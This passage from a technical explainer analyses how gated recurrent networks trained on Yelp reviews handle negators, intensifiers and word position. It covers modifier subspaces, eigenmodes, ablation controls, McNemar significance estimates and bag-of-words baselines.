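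where b(x) = w · J_inp(h*) x is the word's normal effect, a_p is the distance the modifier has pushed the state along m_p, and c_p(x) = w · A_p x is a number specific to the word. The modifier's contribution is an addition, but the formula includes both rules as special cases. If the added amount is −2 b(x) for every word, "not" reverses signs. If it is the same for all positive words and equal and opposite for all negative ones, "not" shifts.

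The barcode of "not" could show which rule the GRU follows more closely. Under reversal, strong words would have proportionally larger barcode values than weak ones, while under a constant shift all positive words would have the same value. The researchers don't report this comparison, and their 200 probes are all strong words, so a trend would be hard to see in the barcodes they plot.

Like the better models of Zhu and colleagues, the formula depends on both the modifier and the word being modified. The numbers a_p depend on the modifier, so "never" can have a stronger effect than "not", and c_p(x) depends on the modified word. I would give this agreement more weight than the supposed agreement about addition, although a model this flexible could fit many patterns of negation, including ones that no English speaker would accept.

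The same formula covers intensifiers. Taboada and colleagues strengthen a word's rating by 15% for "really", 25% for "very" and 50% for "extraordinarily". They use percentages because "truly" adds more to "fantastic" than to "okay". In the GRU, this would appear as a barcode proportional to each word's normal effect. They weaken the rating by 30% for "somewhat" and 50% for "slightly". These downtoners would fit on the negators' side of the modifier plane, closer to the line, since a push too weak to reverse a word's effect would still reduce it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap in human ratings, where "barely" shifted phrases about as much as some negators did. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report where the downtoners lie in their network.

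### Why the main components of activity missed it

The GRU has a line attractor, and a plot of its top two principal components shows the state moving along it in the usual way. The plot doesn't show the effects of modifiers, because they cause little of the variance that PCA picks out. Modifiers are a minority of words, and each affects the state for only a few steps, while the running total moves a long way along the line.

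Modifiers can account for a very small share of the variance in the network's state. For a rough estimate, suppose that one word in twenty is a modifier, that each pushes the state one unit off the line, and that the displacement shrinks by a fifth at every word. The variance in that direction is then about 0.13. If the position along the line has a standard deviation of 5 units, its variance is 25, so the modifier direction accounts for about 0.5% of the total. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 95% or even 99% of the variance would discard it, even though one unit in that direction might be all that separates "good" from "not good".

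Linearising around the line also misses the mechanism, because the linear approximation makes each word's contribution independent of the others. Analysing the eigenmodes at a fixed point can therefore show that a displacement off the line decays within a few tokens, but not that it changes the effect of other words before it decays. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the modifier subspace only because they looked for changes in the input Jacobian, which they had learned to expect from the toy network.

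### Gated networks and the vanilla RNN

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained an LSTM, an update-gate RNN and a vanilla RNN on the Yelp reviews. They repeated most of the analysis on the LSTM and found very similar results, including the same kind of barcodes for "the", "extremely" and "not" and a similar arrangement of negators and intensifiers. They report similar results for the update-gate RNN. All three gated networks gave different scores to "awesome", "extremely awesome" and "not awesome", and to the same three forms of "awful".

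The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace. Its score for "awesome" or "awful" was about the same whatever word came before. Shuffling the words in the reviews hurt the accuracy of the gated networks but not that of the vanilla RNN.

Gates are a fairly direct way to build the mechanism, because they add products of state and word to the update rule. In a vanilla RNN, each unit's sensitivity to a word is a fixed weight multiplied by the slope of the squashing function. A change in the state can make this slope steeper or flatter but not negative, so no single unit can reverse its response.

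Several units together can reverse a word's effect. Suppose that "good" raises one unit that adds 2 to the logit and another that subtracts 1, for a net effect of +1. If "not" drives the first unit to the flat end of its range, "good" no longer moves it, and the net effect becomes −1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo agree that a vanilla RNN could in theory implement their mechanism, and suspect that the problem lies in training it. However, they compare only one selected network of each type, and the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp in the 2019 study was also the one whose state oscillated instead of settling on a line. A network without a steady resting state may have difficulty representing a modifier as a departure from that state, so the missing gates may not be directly responsible for the problem.

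### Double negation, "but" and other open cases

The barcodes describe one modifier acting on one word, starting from a single fixed position on the line, but reviews contain more complicated combinations. In the toy language, the researchers kept "not" from following another "not" within four words, and "extremely" from directly following "extremely", to avoid overly complex effects. They don't report barcodes for pairs of modifiers in the Yelp GRU either.

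The simplest guess is that pushes off the line add up, as they do in the invented network with s and m. Two "not"s in a row would then take m to −3.6, and "good" would be worth −2.6. The second "not" would make the phrase more negative when it should cancel the first. "Not extremely good" would come to +0.4, because the two pushes partly offset each other. The additive guess is defensible for that phrase, since "not extremely good" is milder than "not good". The shifting rule of Taboada and colleagues also gives the milder phrase a less negative score, with −0.25 for "not very good" and −1 for "not good".

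The toy GRU can't have worked by simple addition. Its language allowed "not extremely good", which scores −2 when both rules are applied, so the network must process "extremely" differently after "not". This is possible because a change in the input Jacobian can affect modifiers as well as valence words. It is an open question whether the Yelp GRU has learned anything similar, and computing the barcode of "not extremely" would be an easy way to find out.

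In "not cheap but excellent", a human reader stops applying "not" at "but", and both Taboada and colleagues and Strohm and Klinger build this into their rules. If the displacement only faded with distance, as in the invented network, "excellent" would count slightly against the restaurant, because only two words separate it from "not". The GRU may have learned to avoid this by letting "but" push the state back to the line. The researchers measured the published time constants with padding instead of real words, so we can't tell from them whether "but" has this effect, or what a full stop does to a modifier. "But" could also act as an intensifier, as it does in the program of Taboada and colleagues when a reviewer writes "but the movie was GREAT!"

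Another awkward case is praise for something that didn't happen, as in "This should have been a great movie." Taboada and colleagues' program ignores sentiment words in such clauses, which raised its overall accuracy from 71.35% to 72.66%. A GRU could treat "should" as a modifier that temporarily reduces the effect of both positive and negative words. The barcode of "should" would then look like a weaker version of the barcode of "not".

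Modifiers that come after the word they modify don't fit the mechanism. Strohm and Klinger found that downtoners do this fairly often. By the time the network reads such a modifier, it has already added the valence word to its running total. It can still correct the total, but the correction can depend on the earlier word only if some trace of that word remains outside the total. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expect a network that reads text from right to left to learn these modifiers, like the suffix in "soulless".

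## Why words at the start and end count for more

The GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp reviews gives extra weight to words at the start and end of a review, whereas a pure running total would count a word the same wherever it stands. The first few words count for more because the network starts in a state much like the one that the intensifier "extremely" produces. The last few dozen count for more because their effect on the logit has not yet settled when the network classifies the review.

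### A review begins as if after "extremely"

A recurrent network needs an initial hidden state before it reads anything. In this GRU, the initial state h₀ is a vector of parameters that training adjusts along with the weights. After training, h₀ was far from the line attractor. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect h₀ to lie on the line so that every review begins with a neutral total.

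The researchers found a likely reason by treating the network's starting state, h₀, as if a modifier word had just put the network there. Its barcode resembled that of "extremely", so both positive and negative words count for more at the start of a review. h₀ also had a large component along both directions of the modifier subspace, which decayed when the researchers fed the network 50 padding tokens from that state.

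Suppose that in the invented network with a running total s and a modifier value m, m starts at +1 instead of 0 and shrinks by a fifth at each word. "Good" then adds 2 to the total as the first word, 1.41 as the fifth and 1.13 as the tenth. In the real GRU, if the effect of h₀ decays at the rates measured after modifier words, no more than about 10% of the boost remains after ten words. The boost would then mainly affect perhaps the opening sentence of a 175-word review.

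The boost is brief, but whatever it adds to the total stays there. The barcode is only indirect evidence of this, because it may include changes that later fade. For a word at the start of a long review, only the lasting changes matter.

The GRU can boost the opening words of a review because its input Jacobian changes with the state, and the state is different at the start. A network with fixed linear updates cannot boost just the first ten words of reviews that vary in length, because a word's effect on the final state depends on how many words come after it, not on how many came before. An eigenvalue slightly above 1 would give early words more weight, but the advantage would build up gradually over the whole review.

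### Taking the boost away

To test whether the boost matters, the researchers removed the part of h₀ that lies in the two-dimensional modifier subspace and ran the otherwise unchanged GRU from the new starting state. Accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points on the test set (68 reviews) and by 0.23 points on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing a random two-dimensional subspace from h₀ had no effect on accuracy.

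The random control is weaker than it seems because it moves the starting state, h₀, much less than the real test does. The researchers number the GRU's eigenmodes up to at least 194, so its hidden state has at least that many dimensions, and a random plane would contain only about 1% of the squared length of h₀. A stricter control would move h₀ as far as the real test does, but in a different direction.

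Removing the modifier component may also shift the starting total. A displacement at right angles to the line can still move the state along it while decaying, as the push (0, 1) did in the two-unit example. Without the component, every review could therefore start slightly too positive or too negative, by the same amount. Some of the 68 errors might come from that shift instead of the lost emphasis. Refitting the readout's constant b after the removal would separate the two causes.

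### Late words have not yet settled

When the researchers fed the GRU a valence word and then padding, the word's effect on the logit was large at first and shrank over about 50 tokens to a steady value. This pattern was consistent across many positive and negative words. By the time the network classifies a long review, the effect of a word in the middle has shrunk to its steady value, but the effect of a word near the end has not. The later word can therefore count for more without the network processing it differently.

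The linear approximation describes this well. In its sum over eigenmodes, the slowest mode supplies the steady value. Any other mode a adds a temporary amount to the logit if the word pushes the state along it (ℓ_a · J_inp x is not zero) and the readout responds to it (w · r_a is not zero). At a typical fixed point on the line, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found two such modes with large effects, numbered 78 and 194, with time constants of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens. The last column of this table shows the resulting weight for a hypothetical word with a steady value of 1 and an initial extra 0.5 from each of these two modes.

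| Words after it | Left of mode 78 | Left of mode 194 | Weight of the invented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 77% | 47% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 1.41 |
| 20 | 36% | 5% | 1.20 |
| 50 | 8% | under 0.1% | 1.04 |

These time constants agree with the 50 tokens the effect takes to settle. They also fit the researchers' estimate that the emphasis covers roughly the last 20 tokens, although in the table a word 20 places from the end still gets some emphasis.

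The GRU gives more weight to words at the start and end because it classifies from its final state alone. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) instead averaged an LSTM's outputs over all the words of a review. If that LSTM kept an exact running total, early words would count for more, because the first word would contribute to every output in the average and the last word to only one.

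### Removing the two modes, and waiting them out

The researchers tested the two modes on single words. In the linearised network, removing either mode strongly changed the immediate effect of positive and negative words. They then gave the full GRU the words "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful", with and without the part of the hidden state that lies in the two modes. Without that part, the temporary effect was smaller or absent.

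This test identifies the source of the temporary effect, but the researchers did not run it on whole reviews, so it does not measure how much the effect helps classification. To measure that, they added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, which gave the temporary effects time to decay before the GRU produced its label.

Suppose the contribution of a complaint in the middle of a review has settled at −1.5, and the last word is the invented one from the table. When the review ends, the last word contributes +2, so the total is +0.5 and the label is "positive". After 50 padding tokens, the last word contributes only +1.04, so the total is −0.46 and the label is "negative".

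On the real reviews, padding reduced test accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.2 points, or 1,000 reviews. Padding also gives the running total 50 more steps to drift, so some of the changed labels may not be due to the two modes. Running the test set with the modes removed and no padding would show how many labels change because of the modes.

### Are 68 and 20 reviews more than chance?

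The reported losses imply about 40,000 test reviews and 500,000 training reviews. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, list 38,000 and 560,000. All four review counts are rounded percentages of round totals, so they are probably approximate, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The GRU labels 95.84% of the test reviews correctly. With 40,000 reviews, the standard error of that figure is

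√(0.9584 × 0.0416 / 40,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. The loss of 0.17 points is less than twice as large, and the loss of 0.05 points is only half as large. By this yardstick neither result is convincing.

But the yardstick is too strict, because both versions of the network label the same reviews. A review that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so most of the sampling error cancels. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test items as a paired test. This ratio grows with the correlation between the two sets of results, so it should be larger for a network and a slightly altered copy of it.

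McNemar's test is the usual paired test for two classifiers, and it uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If the alteration makes n₁ correct labels wrong and n₂ wrong labels correct, the statistic, as *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) sets it out, is

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The researchers give only the net loss, n₁ − n₂. A loss of 68 could mean that 68 labels changed, all for the worse, or that 1,068 changed for the worse and 1,000 for the better. The first would be overwhelming evidence of an effect and the second would be unremarkable. We can still work out how many labels could have changed before each result stopped being significant:

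| Alteration | Reviews | Net loss | Significant if fewer labels changed than | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier component removed from h₀ | test | 68 | about 1,200 | 3% |
| 50 padding tokens added | test | 20 | about 100 | 0.26% |
| Modifier component removed from h₀ | training | 1,150 | about 344,000 | 69% |
| 50 padding tokens added | training | 1,000 | about 260,000 | 52% |

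The loss of 68 is probably real. The intact GRU makes only about 1,660 errors on the test set. If 1,200 labels changed with a net loss of 68, the altered starting state must have corrected 566 of those errors, about a third, which is hard to believe of such a small change. The loss of 20 is much less certain, since padding could easily change more than 100 of the 40,000 labels.

Whether a comparison between two classifiers is worth running can depend on how often they agree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a test set of 500 items has only about a 25% chance of detecting a real improvement, but would be large enough if the two models agreed on 97.5% of the items. Publishing n₁ and n₂ for the GRU would show whether its comparison was worth running.

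Both losses on the training set are far too large to be sampling noise. However, training fitted h₀ and all the weights to those reviews, so the losses may partly reflect patterns that do not carry over to new ones. This could explain why the padding loss is four times as large on the training set as on the test set, but the difference could also be chance. If padding changed about 1,000 test labels, the 95% margin of error on the test loss would be about 0.16 points, just enough for the interval to include the training-set loss of 0.2.

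All the figures come from one GRU, chosen because it performed best, and another training run might produce a different starting state. The tests show that this GRU relies on its position effects, but they don't show that networks in general need them. Training tuned the readout with these effects present, so removing them could lower the GRU's accuracy even if a network that never had them would classify just as well.

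### Where reviewers put their verdicts

Training might favour the two ends of a review because reviewers tend to state their overall opinion there. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews, suggested that a review might open with a general verdict, go on to the plot and close with a summary of the author's views. The researchers trained classifiers on words labelled by whether they came from the first quarter, middle half or last quarter of a review, but the results differed little from those without the labels. However, a quarter of an average Yelp review is about 44 words, several times longer than the GRU's opening boost, and the researchers suggested that a finer notion of position might do better.

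In *Last but Definitely not Least*, Becker and Aharonson (2010) concluded from two psychological experiments that programs should concentrate on the end of a text to find its polarity efficiently. This would make the GRU's emphasis on the end useful, although the small loss from padding suggests that most of the GRU's classifications do not depend on that emphasis.

Gated networks do not favour the ends on every task. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained an LSTM to read a list of random integers and then judge whether particular integers had been on it. Its accuracy was the same for early, middle and late items. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, remembered the earliest items best. The LSTM's even performance makes it more plausible that the GRU learned its position effects from the reviews, although remembering an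 item is not the same as weighting it in a sum.

### A sum whose weights depend on position

The position effects show that this GRU's score depends on word order as well as on which words appear. Moving "awful" from the middle of a review to the beginning makes the score more negative, even though the review contains the same words. This differs from the solution that ignores word order, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues described in 2019 as consistent with the line attractor mechanism.

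The running total survives because both effects work through it or on top of it. The opening boost changes how far a word moves the state along the line, and the line then stores the larger amount. At the end, the temporary effects fade to a steady value that is not zero, and this steady value is the word's contribution to the total. Leaving modifiers aside, the score is roughly

logit ≈ c + Σ_t β(x_t) × [1 + s(t) + e(T − t)]

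where β(x_t) is the steady weight of the word at position t, T is the length of the review, s is the boost at the start and e the boost at the end. Both boosts shrink towards zero in the middle. (In the GRU they also differ from word to word.) This is still a sum in which each word contributes separately. To find a word's contribution one needs its position but not its neighbours, whereas "not bad" requires both words together.

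In an average review, well over a hundred words keep nearly their steady weights despite the boosts. That may be why Aitken and colleagues, who found roughly uniform word effects in their news classifiers, concluded that order has little influence there. A boost confined to the first ten words would barely change an average over the whole text.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of these effects, because a boost changes the label only if the rest of the review is nearly balanced, and an opening or closing verdict usually agrees with the words in between. The GRU still labels about 95.7% of test reviews correctly without the modifier component of h₀, even though a bag-of-words model gains up to 0.8 points on Yelp when it can weight the two ends separately. The average change in the logit would show how strongly the GRU emphasises the ends, including in the many reviews whose label stays the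 same.

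## What happens when parts of the hidden state are removed

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the directions they had found in the hidden state have the effects they attributed to them. When they removed the whole modifier subspace while the Yelp GRU processed reviews, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Removing the boost from the starting state, or padding the end of a review, lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point. They also ran a smaller removal experiment on their toy network.

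A direction of the hidden state might change reliably after "not" and still not affect how the network treats "good", because neither the readout nor the processing of later words depends on it. To find out whether it has an effect, one has to change the state in that direction and see whether the output changes, because observation alone can't show this.

Observation can also fail to distinguish between mechanisms. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) discuss three models of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable trajectories. One decays towards a point attractor, one integrates along a line attractor, and one settles into either of two wells. These closely resemble the leaky integrator, line attractor and latch that could each classify a review.

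The researchers simulated all three systems and repeatedly forced individual variables to chosen values, so that those variables no longer depended on their own past. They then fitted a linear and a nonlinear model to the results. The linear model recovered the point attractor and the line attractor but merged the third system's two wells into a single fixed point, while the nonlinear model recovered all three systems. The interventions therefore helped only when the fitted model was flexible enough to represent the true mechanism.

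No model has to be fitted to a trained sentiment network, but the proposed explanation is much simpler than the network's update F. It reduces the hundreds of numbers in the hidden state to a position along a line and a few modifier coordinates. Intervening on the hidden state tests whether those few quantities have the claimed effects when the full network runs, including over long stretches of text where a linear approximation becomes inaccurate.

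### Removing one mode from the toy network

In the toy GRU, "extremely" pushes the state mainly along one fast-decaying eigenmode, and "not" along an oscillating pair. To identify these modes, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed the recurrent Jacobian at the fixed point h* closest to each modifier's h_mod. Besides the slow eigenvalue that belongs to the line, three eigenvalues stood well apart from the rest.

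They then measured the angle between the modifier's push, h_mod − h*, and each left eigenvector. The smaller the angle, the more of the push enters the corresponding mode.

For the removal itself, they took away the component of h_mod along one left eigenvector, fed in a valence word and recorded the error in the output. They repeated this for every mode, always removing the two members of an oscillating pair together, and ranked the modes by the damage. Removing mode 99 alone abolished the effect of "extremely" on "bad", so that "extremely bad" counted about the same as "bad". Removing modes 69 and 70 abolished the effect of "not" on "bad", even with three filler words in between. (The example they print, "not the the bad", has only two.)

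One mode, or one pair, accounted for nearly the whole effect, and the angles had already pointed to the same modes. This makes the result more convincing than a search through about a hundred modes for the most damaging one, which is certain to find some damage. But the researchers show the result for only one valence word in one network.

Removing a component along a left eigenvector removes one mode but also alters others. In the invented two-unit network with left eigenvector (1, 1), the displacement (0, 1) consists of 1 unit of the slow mode, (1, 0), and −1 unit of the fast mode, (1, −1). Removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which eliminates the slow mode but also halves the fast one. Subtracting r_1 (ℓ_1 · d) from the displacement d would remove the slow mode alone, leaving (−1, 1). In the toy GRU, some of the damage could in principle come from these side effects.

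### Removing the modifier subspace from the Yelp network

For real reviews, the researchers removed the top three components of the modifier subspace instead of individual modes. If the columns of V are three perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the network now runs as

h_t = (I − VVᵀ) F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

After each word, the researchers removed the hidden state's component in the three directions. A modifier could still move the state in those directions, but that change was erased before the next word. As a control, they ran the same network with a random three-dimensional subspace removed.

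They first reran their three short test reviews, one plain ("This movie is awesome. I like it."), one intensified and one negated. With the modifier subspace removed, the logit followed nearly the same trajectory for all three, which was roughly the plain review's normal trajectory. The network therefore classified the negated review, "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it.", as positive. Removing the random subspace did not noticeably change any of the three trajectories.

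On the whole test set, removing the random subspace had a negligible effect on accuracy. Removing the modifier subspace lowered accuracy to about the level the intact GRU reaches on reviews with shuffled words. This loss of four points nearly doubles the GRU's normal error rate of about 4%, but the network still labels about 92% of reviews correctly without the effects of modifiers. The researchers conclude that components beyond the top three contribute little to accuracy, although the barcodes of the seventh and ninth suggest they may have subtle effects on modifiers.

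Equal accuracy doesn't prove that shuffling and removal have the same effect, because two networks can both be 92% accurate and fail on different reviews. One could check by running the altered network on shuffled text. If the subspace contains everything the GRU uses to exploit word order, shuffling should barely reduce accuracy further. The account also predicts that the new errors fall mainly on reviews with important negators and intensifiers. A small part of the loss occurs because the projection also removes the emphasis on opening words, which by itself added 0.17 points of accuracy.

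### How strict the control is

Removing a random subspace is a weak control, as it was in the test on the starting state, because a random subspace contains little of the network's activity. The modifier subspace was chosen because the hidden state moves into it. Removing almost any subspace that the network uses might do more damage than removing a random one, whether or not it has anything to do with modifiers.

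A stricter control would remove three other directions, at right angles to both the line and the modifier subspace, in which the hidden state varies about as much over the test reviews as it does in the modifier subspace. If removing them left "not awesome" negative and accuracy unchanged, the damage from removing the modifier subspace would have to come from what that subspace stores and not from how much the hidden state varies there.

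The random control can reduce the running total, because a random subspace overlaps slightly with the line. In a network with 256 units, three random directions contain on average 3/256, or about 1.2%, of a vector's squared length. Each projection would therefore shorten the running total by up to about 1.2% if the network quickly damps the sideways displacement the projection causes. At that maximum rate, only 13% of the first word's effect would remain after 175 words. Accuracy hardly changed, so either the actual loss was much smaller or accuracy on Yelp reviews is a poor way to detect such a loss.

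Counting reportedly survives when the modifier subspace is removed, but this result is partly built into the design. The researchers made the subspace orthogonal to the line specifically to keep valence effects out of the subspace, so removing it cannot directly change the position along the line.

It isn't guaranteed, however. A push at right angles to the line can still end up on it, as the push (0, 1) does in the two-unit network. Removing the second unit's activity after every word would erase that push before any of it reached the line, so the word would not be counted. The plain review's normal trajectory suggests that little of the evidence from "awesome" and "like" passes through the modifier subspace. Comparing word weights before and after the removal would show whether the same is true for the rest of the vocabulary.

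Setting a component to zero could also have a side effect. If states on the line have a value of 3 in some direction, and modifiers raise it to 4 or lower it to 2, then zero is further from the usual value than any modifier moves the state. The projection would then act like a strong modifier that never wears off. Again, the plain review's trajectory is evidence against a large effect. Replacing the component with its usual value on the line would avoid the problem.

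Even with a perfect control, removal can show only that the GRU needs these directions to process modifiers, not that they are enough. To test whether they are enough, one could record the three coordinates just after "not", insert them into a state that has never received the word, and then feed in "good". If the score falls as it does after a real "not", the three coordinates are enough to produce the negator's effect. The barcodes of the modifier components come close to this test, but they are calculated from the Jacobian and do not show how the full network responds to an inserted displacement.

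### Moving the state along the line and off it

No one has run a comparable test on the line itself in these networks. We would learn very little from removing it, because the readout points along the line. Without the hidden state's component along the line, the network would give nearly every review the same score, even if it stored the evidence elsewhere and only passed it to the line at the end. We would learn more by moving the state during a review and letting the network continue.

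Suppose that one adds a small displacement d to the state when k words remain. In the linear approximation, the slow mode changes the final logit by

(w · r_1) λ_1^k (ℓ_1 · d)

With λ_1 = 0.999 and 100 words remaining, about 90% of the lasting shift should survive to the end. In a leaky integrator with λ_1 = 0.98, only 13% would. In a latch, a small push would vanish unless it carried the state over the saddle, in which case it would grow. Repeating the push at different positions and sizes would therefore distinguish these three cases.

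A push d off the line should decay within a few words or a few dozen, depending on the modes it enters. The state should then return to the line at a point shifted from its old position in proportion to ℓ_1 · d, so a test of decay alone would use a push for which that product is zero. A push into the modifier subspace should also fade, but if valence words arrive before it does, the changes to their contributions would stay in the total.

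Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, pushed neural activity both along and off an apparent line attractor in the hypothalamus of mice. They let head-fixed mice watch other mice fight, identified neurons that contributed to the attractor, and used light to activate selected cells. The effects of successive pulses along the line added up and persisted, while activity pushed off the line quickly returned to it. The researchers could reach only some of the neurons, whereas every unit in a sentiment network can be set to any value.

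A trained network also allows a test that is much harder in an animal, which is to copy the position along the line from one review into another. Suppose that two reviews contribute these invented amounts to the total:

| Review | First half | Second half | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| B | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| B, with A's position copied in halfway | +3 from A | +0.5 | +3.5 |

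If the line stores all the evidence, the altered run of B should end at +3.5 and change its label to "positive". If the line stores only 80% of it and the rest lies in other directions, the run should end at about +2.5. A second test would be to copy everything except the position on the line. The label should hardly change if the line stores the evidence.

### Random pushes and a marginal direction

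Researchers have recently intervened on several other kinds of recurrent network, and their experimental designs show what would and wouldn't work for a line attractor. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control an agent in mazes and video games. The agent attempts the same task many times, keeping its hidden state between attempts. Once it has mastered the task, its hidden state follows a closed loop, called a limit cycle.

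To test whether the loop attracts nearby states, the researchers added a random displacement to the hidden state at a single step and left the weights unchanged. In most environments, the state soon returned to the same loop. In two games with many moving objects, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, it sometimes stayed away from the loop for much longer. They also measured the average rate at which a slightly displaced run separates from an undisturbed one. This rate was negative for trained networks, meaning the runs converged, and positive for untrained ones.

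The same test would be misleading for a line attractor. In 512 dimensions, a typical random push has only about 4% of its length along any one direction. In a sentiment network, the rest of the push would decay, so the distance between the two runs would shrink to roughly 4% of its original size and then stay there. Averaged over 175 words, that is a convergence rate of about −0.018 per word, even though the part of the push along the line has not decayed at all. A test for a line attractor therefore has to push the hidden state along the line itself.

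### Scaling a slow mode

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) targeted a single slow mode and predicted the result. They studied networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by applying the same layers to a hidden state repeatedly until it settles on a solution. Near the solution, the state often oscillates before it comes to rest. It flips from side to side in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and follows a slow spiral in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

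They used left eigenvectors to split the displacement from the solution into a part u in the slow mode and a remainder e. They then multiplied u by α, which was 1, ½ or 0, kept e exactly the same and let the unmodified network run on. The linear approximation predicts that the slow mode changes the remainder after k steps by

α Q J^k U u

where J is the recurrent Jacobian, U turns the coordinate u back into a displacement, and Q removes the component in the directions of U. Nothing in this prediction was fitted to the later behaviour of the network. It closely matched the measured response in both models. Halving the slow component halved its effect, and removing it made the network settle sooner by about the predicted amount. In FPRM, the decoded answer stayed the same.

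This is a stronger test of a slow mode than a removal that only lowers accuracy, because the result can be checked against a prediction at every step and for every scaling factor. To repeat it on a sentiment network, one could scale the displacement along the slow mode by a factor α halfway through a review, then feed in the same remaining words each time. If the line attractor account is right, setting α to ½ should halve the contribution of the first half of the review and leave that of the second half unchanged. This prediction would be harder to meet than in the puzzle solvers, because new words would keep moving a sentiment network to states where its Jacobians are slightly different. Park and Rusch tested the puzzle solvers close to a fixed point with no further input.

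Park and Rusch also suppressed FPRM's oscillation repeatedly instead of once. From a chosen step onwards, they halved the part of every update that lay along the oscillating direction. As a control, they removed a comparable amount of movement along a direction that did not oscillate. The test on the Yelp GRU lacked this kind of matching.

| Suppression | Change in final accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
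|---|---|---|
| Oscillating direction, before the answer had stabilised | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Matched control, before the answer had stabilised | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Oscillating direction, after the answer had stabilised | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The early and late results differ sharply, so a mode can be dispensable at one stage and useful at another. An experiment that removes a direction at every step, as in the Yelp GRU, cannot separate these stages. The comparison with the control is less certain, because the intervals overlap and removing the matched control subspace may itself have done some damage. Removing a random subspace with little activity would probably not have revealed that damage.

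### Turning a mechanism up as well as down

An explanation should also let us predict what happens when we strengthen the proposed mechanism. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, using vanilla RNNs trained to switch at random between a few modes of output. The networks receive only noise as input, and their state lingers in one region before moving quickly to another. They traced these switches to two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction of travel, and to larger populations that accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons.

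Silencing the kick neurons kept the state trapped in its region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. Silencing or doubling the noise that reaches the kick neurons through the larger populations had matching effects. These results support both links in the proposed chain, from noise to kick and from kick to switch. Manipulating neurons outside those populations left the switching intact. Each altered run began from the same state and received the same noise as an unaltered one, so chance differences in the noise could not explain the results.

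One could apply the same test to the Yelp GRU's modifiers by multiplying the displacement after "not" by a factor μ before the next word arrives. In the invented network with a running total s and a modifier value m, "good" after "not" has a value of 1 − 2μ. Removing the displacement gives +1, halving it gives 0, leaving it alone gives −1 and doubling it gives −3. The bilinear formula for the GRU also predicts a straight-line relation between μ and the value of the next word, with a different slope for each word. If removing the subspace only disrupted the network, there would be no reason to expect such a relation.

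### Keeping only the proposed variables

Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether a low-dimensional summary is sufficient. They related the agent's hidden states to its routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of directions in two sets of data that are most strongly correlated. They then inserted hidden states from successful behaviour into an agent that had not yet explored its surroundings.

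With only the most strongly correlated dimensions of the inserted state kept and all the others randomised, the agent went straight to the efficient route. The peak of its convergence times moved from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomising only the top dimensions removed this advantage, and the agent explored as usual. This loss cannot be a general consequence of disturbing the network, because randomising most of the hidden state in the first test did little harm.

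For the Yelp GRU, the corresponding summary would have four numbers, one for the position along the line and three for the modifier subspace. To test it, one could keep these four numbers at some point in a review and replace the rest of the hidden state with values from another review, which are more realistic than random noise. The replacement would be made at least 50 words before the end so that the temporary effects of earlier words can fade. If the final logits barely changed, the four numbers would capture nearly everything the GRU retains from the words it has read. If the logits changed a lot, how they changed would show where to look for the missing evidence.

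## How much of the accuracy counting accounts for

A bag-of-words model can only add up word weights, so its accuracy shows what counting alone can achieve on a given dataset. On Yelp, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report 93.57% accuracy for this model and 95.84% for the GRU. Random guessing would get half the labels right, so counting achieves 95% of the GRU's improvement over guessing. But the 2.27-point difference also means that the GRU makes 35% fewer errors, about 1,660 instead of 2,570 on 40,000 test reviews.

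### Word counts against trained networks

The 2019 and 2020 studies report these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Yelp, 2019 | Yelp, 2020 | IMDB, 2019 | IMDB, 2020 | Stanford treebank, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 93.57 | 88.53 | 89.47 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96 | 92.96 | 87.08 | 89.55 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67 | 95.67 | 87.96 | 89.43 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 95.84 | 86.86 | 89.63 | 80.25 |
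| LSTM | 95.05 | 95.05 | 86.93 | 91.59 | 80.09 |

In the 2019 results of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the gated networks clearly beat the bag-of-words model only on Yelp. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every network by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On the Stanford treebank, the best network was half a point ahead, which could easily be chance. The treebank is so small that even if a fifth of its sentences served as the test set, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

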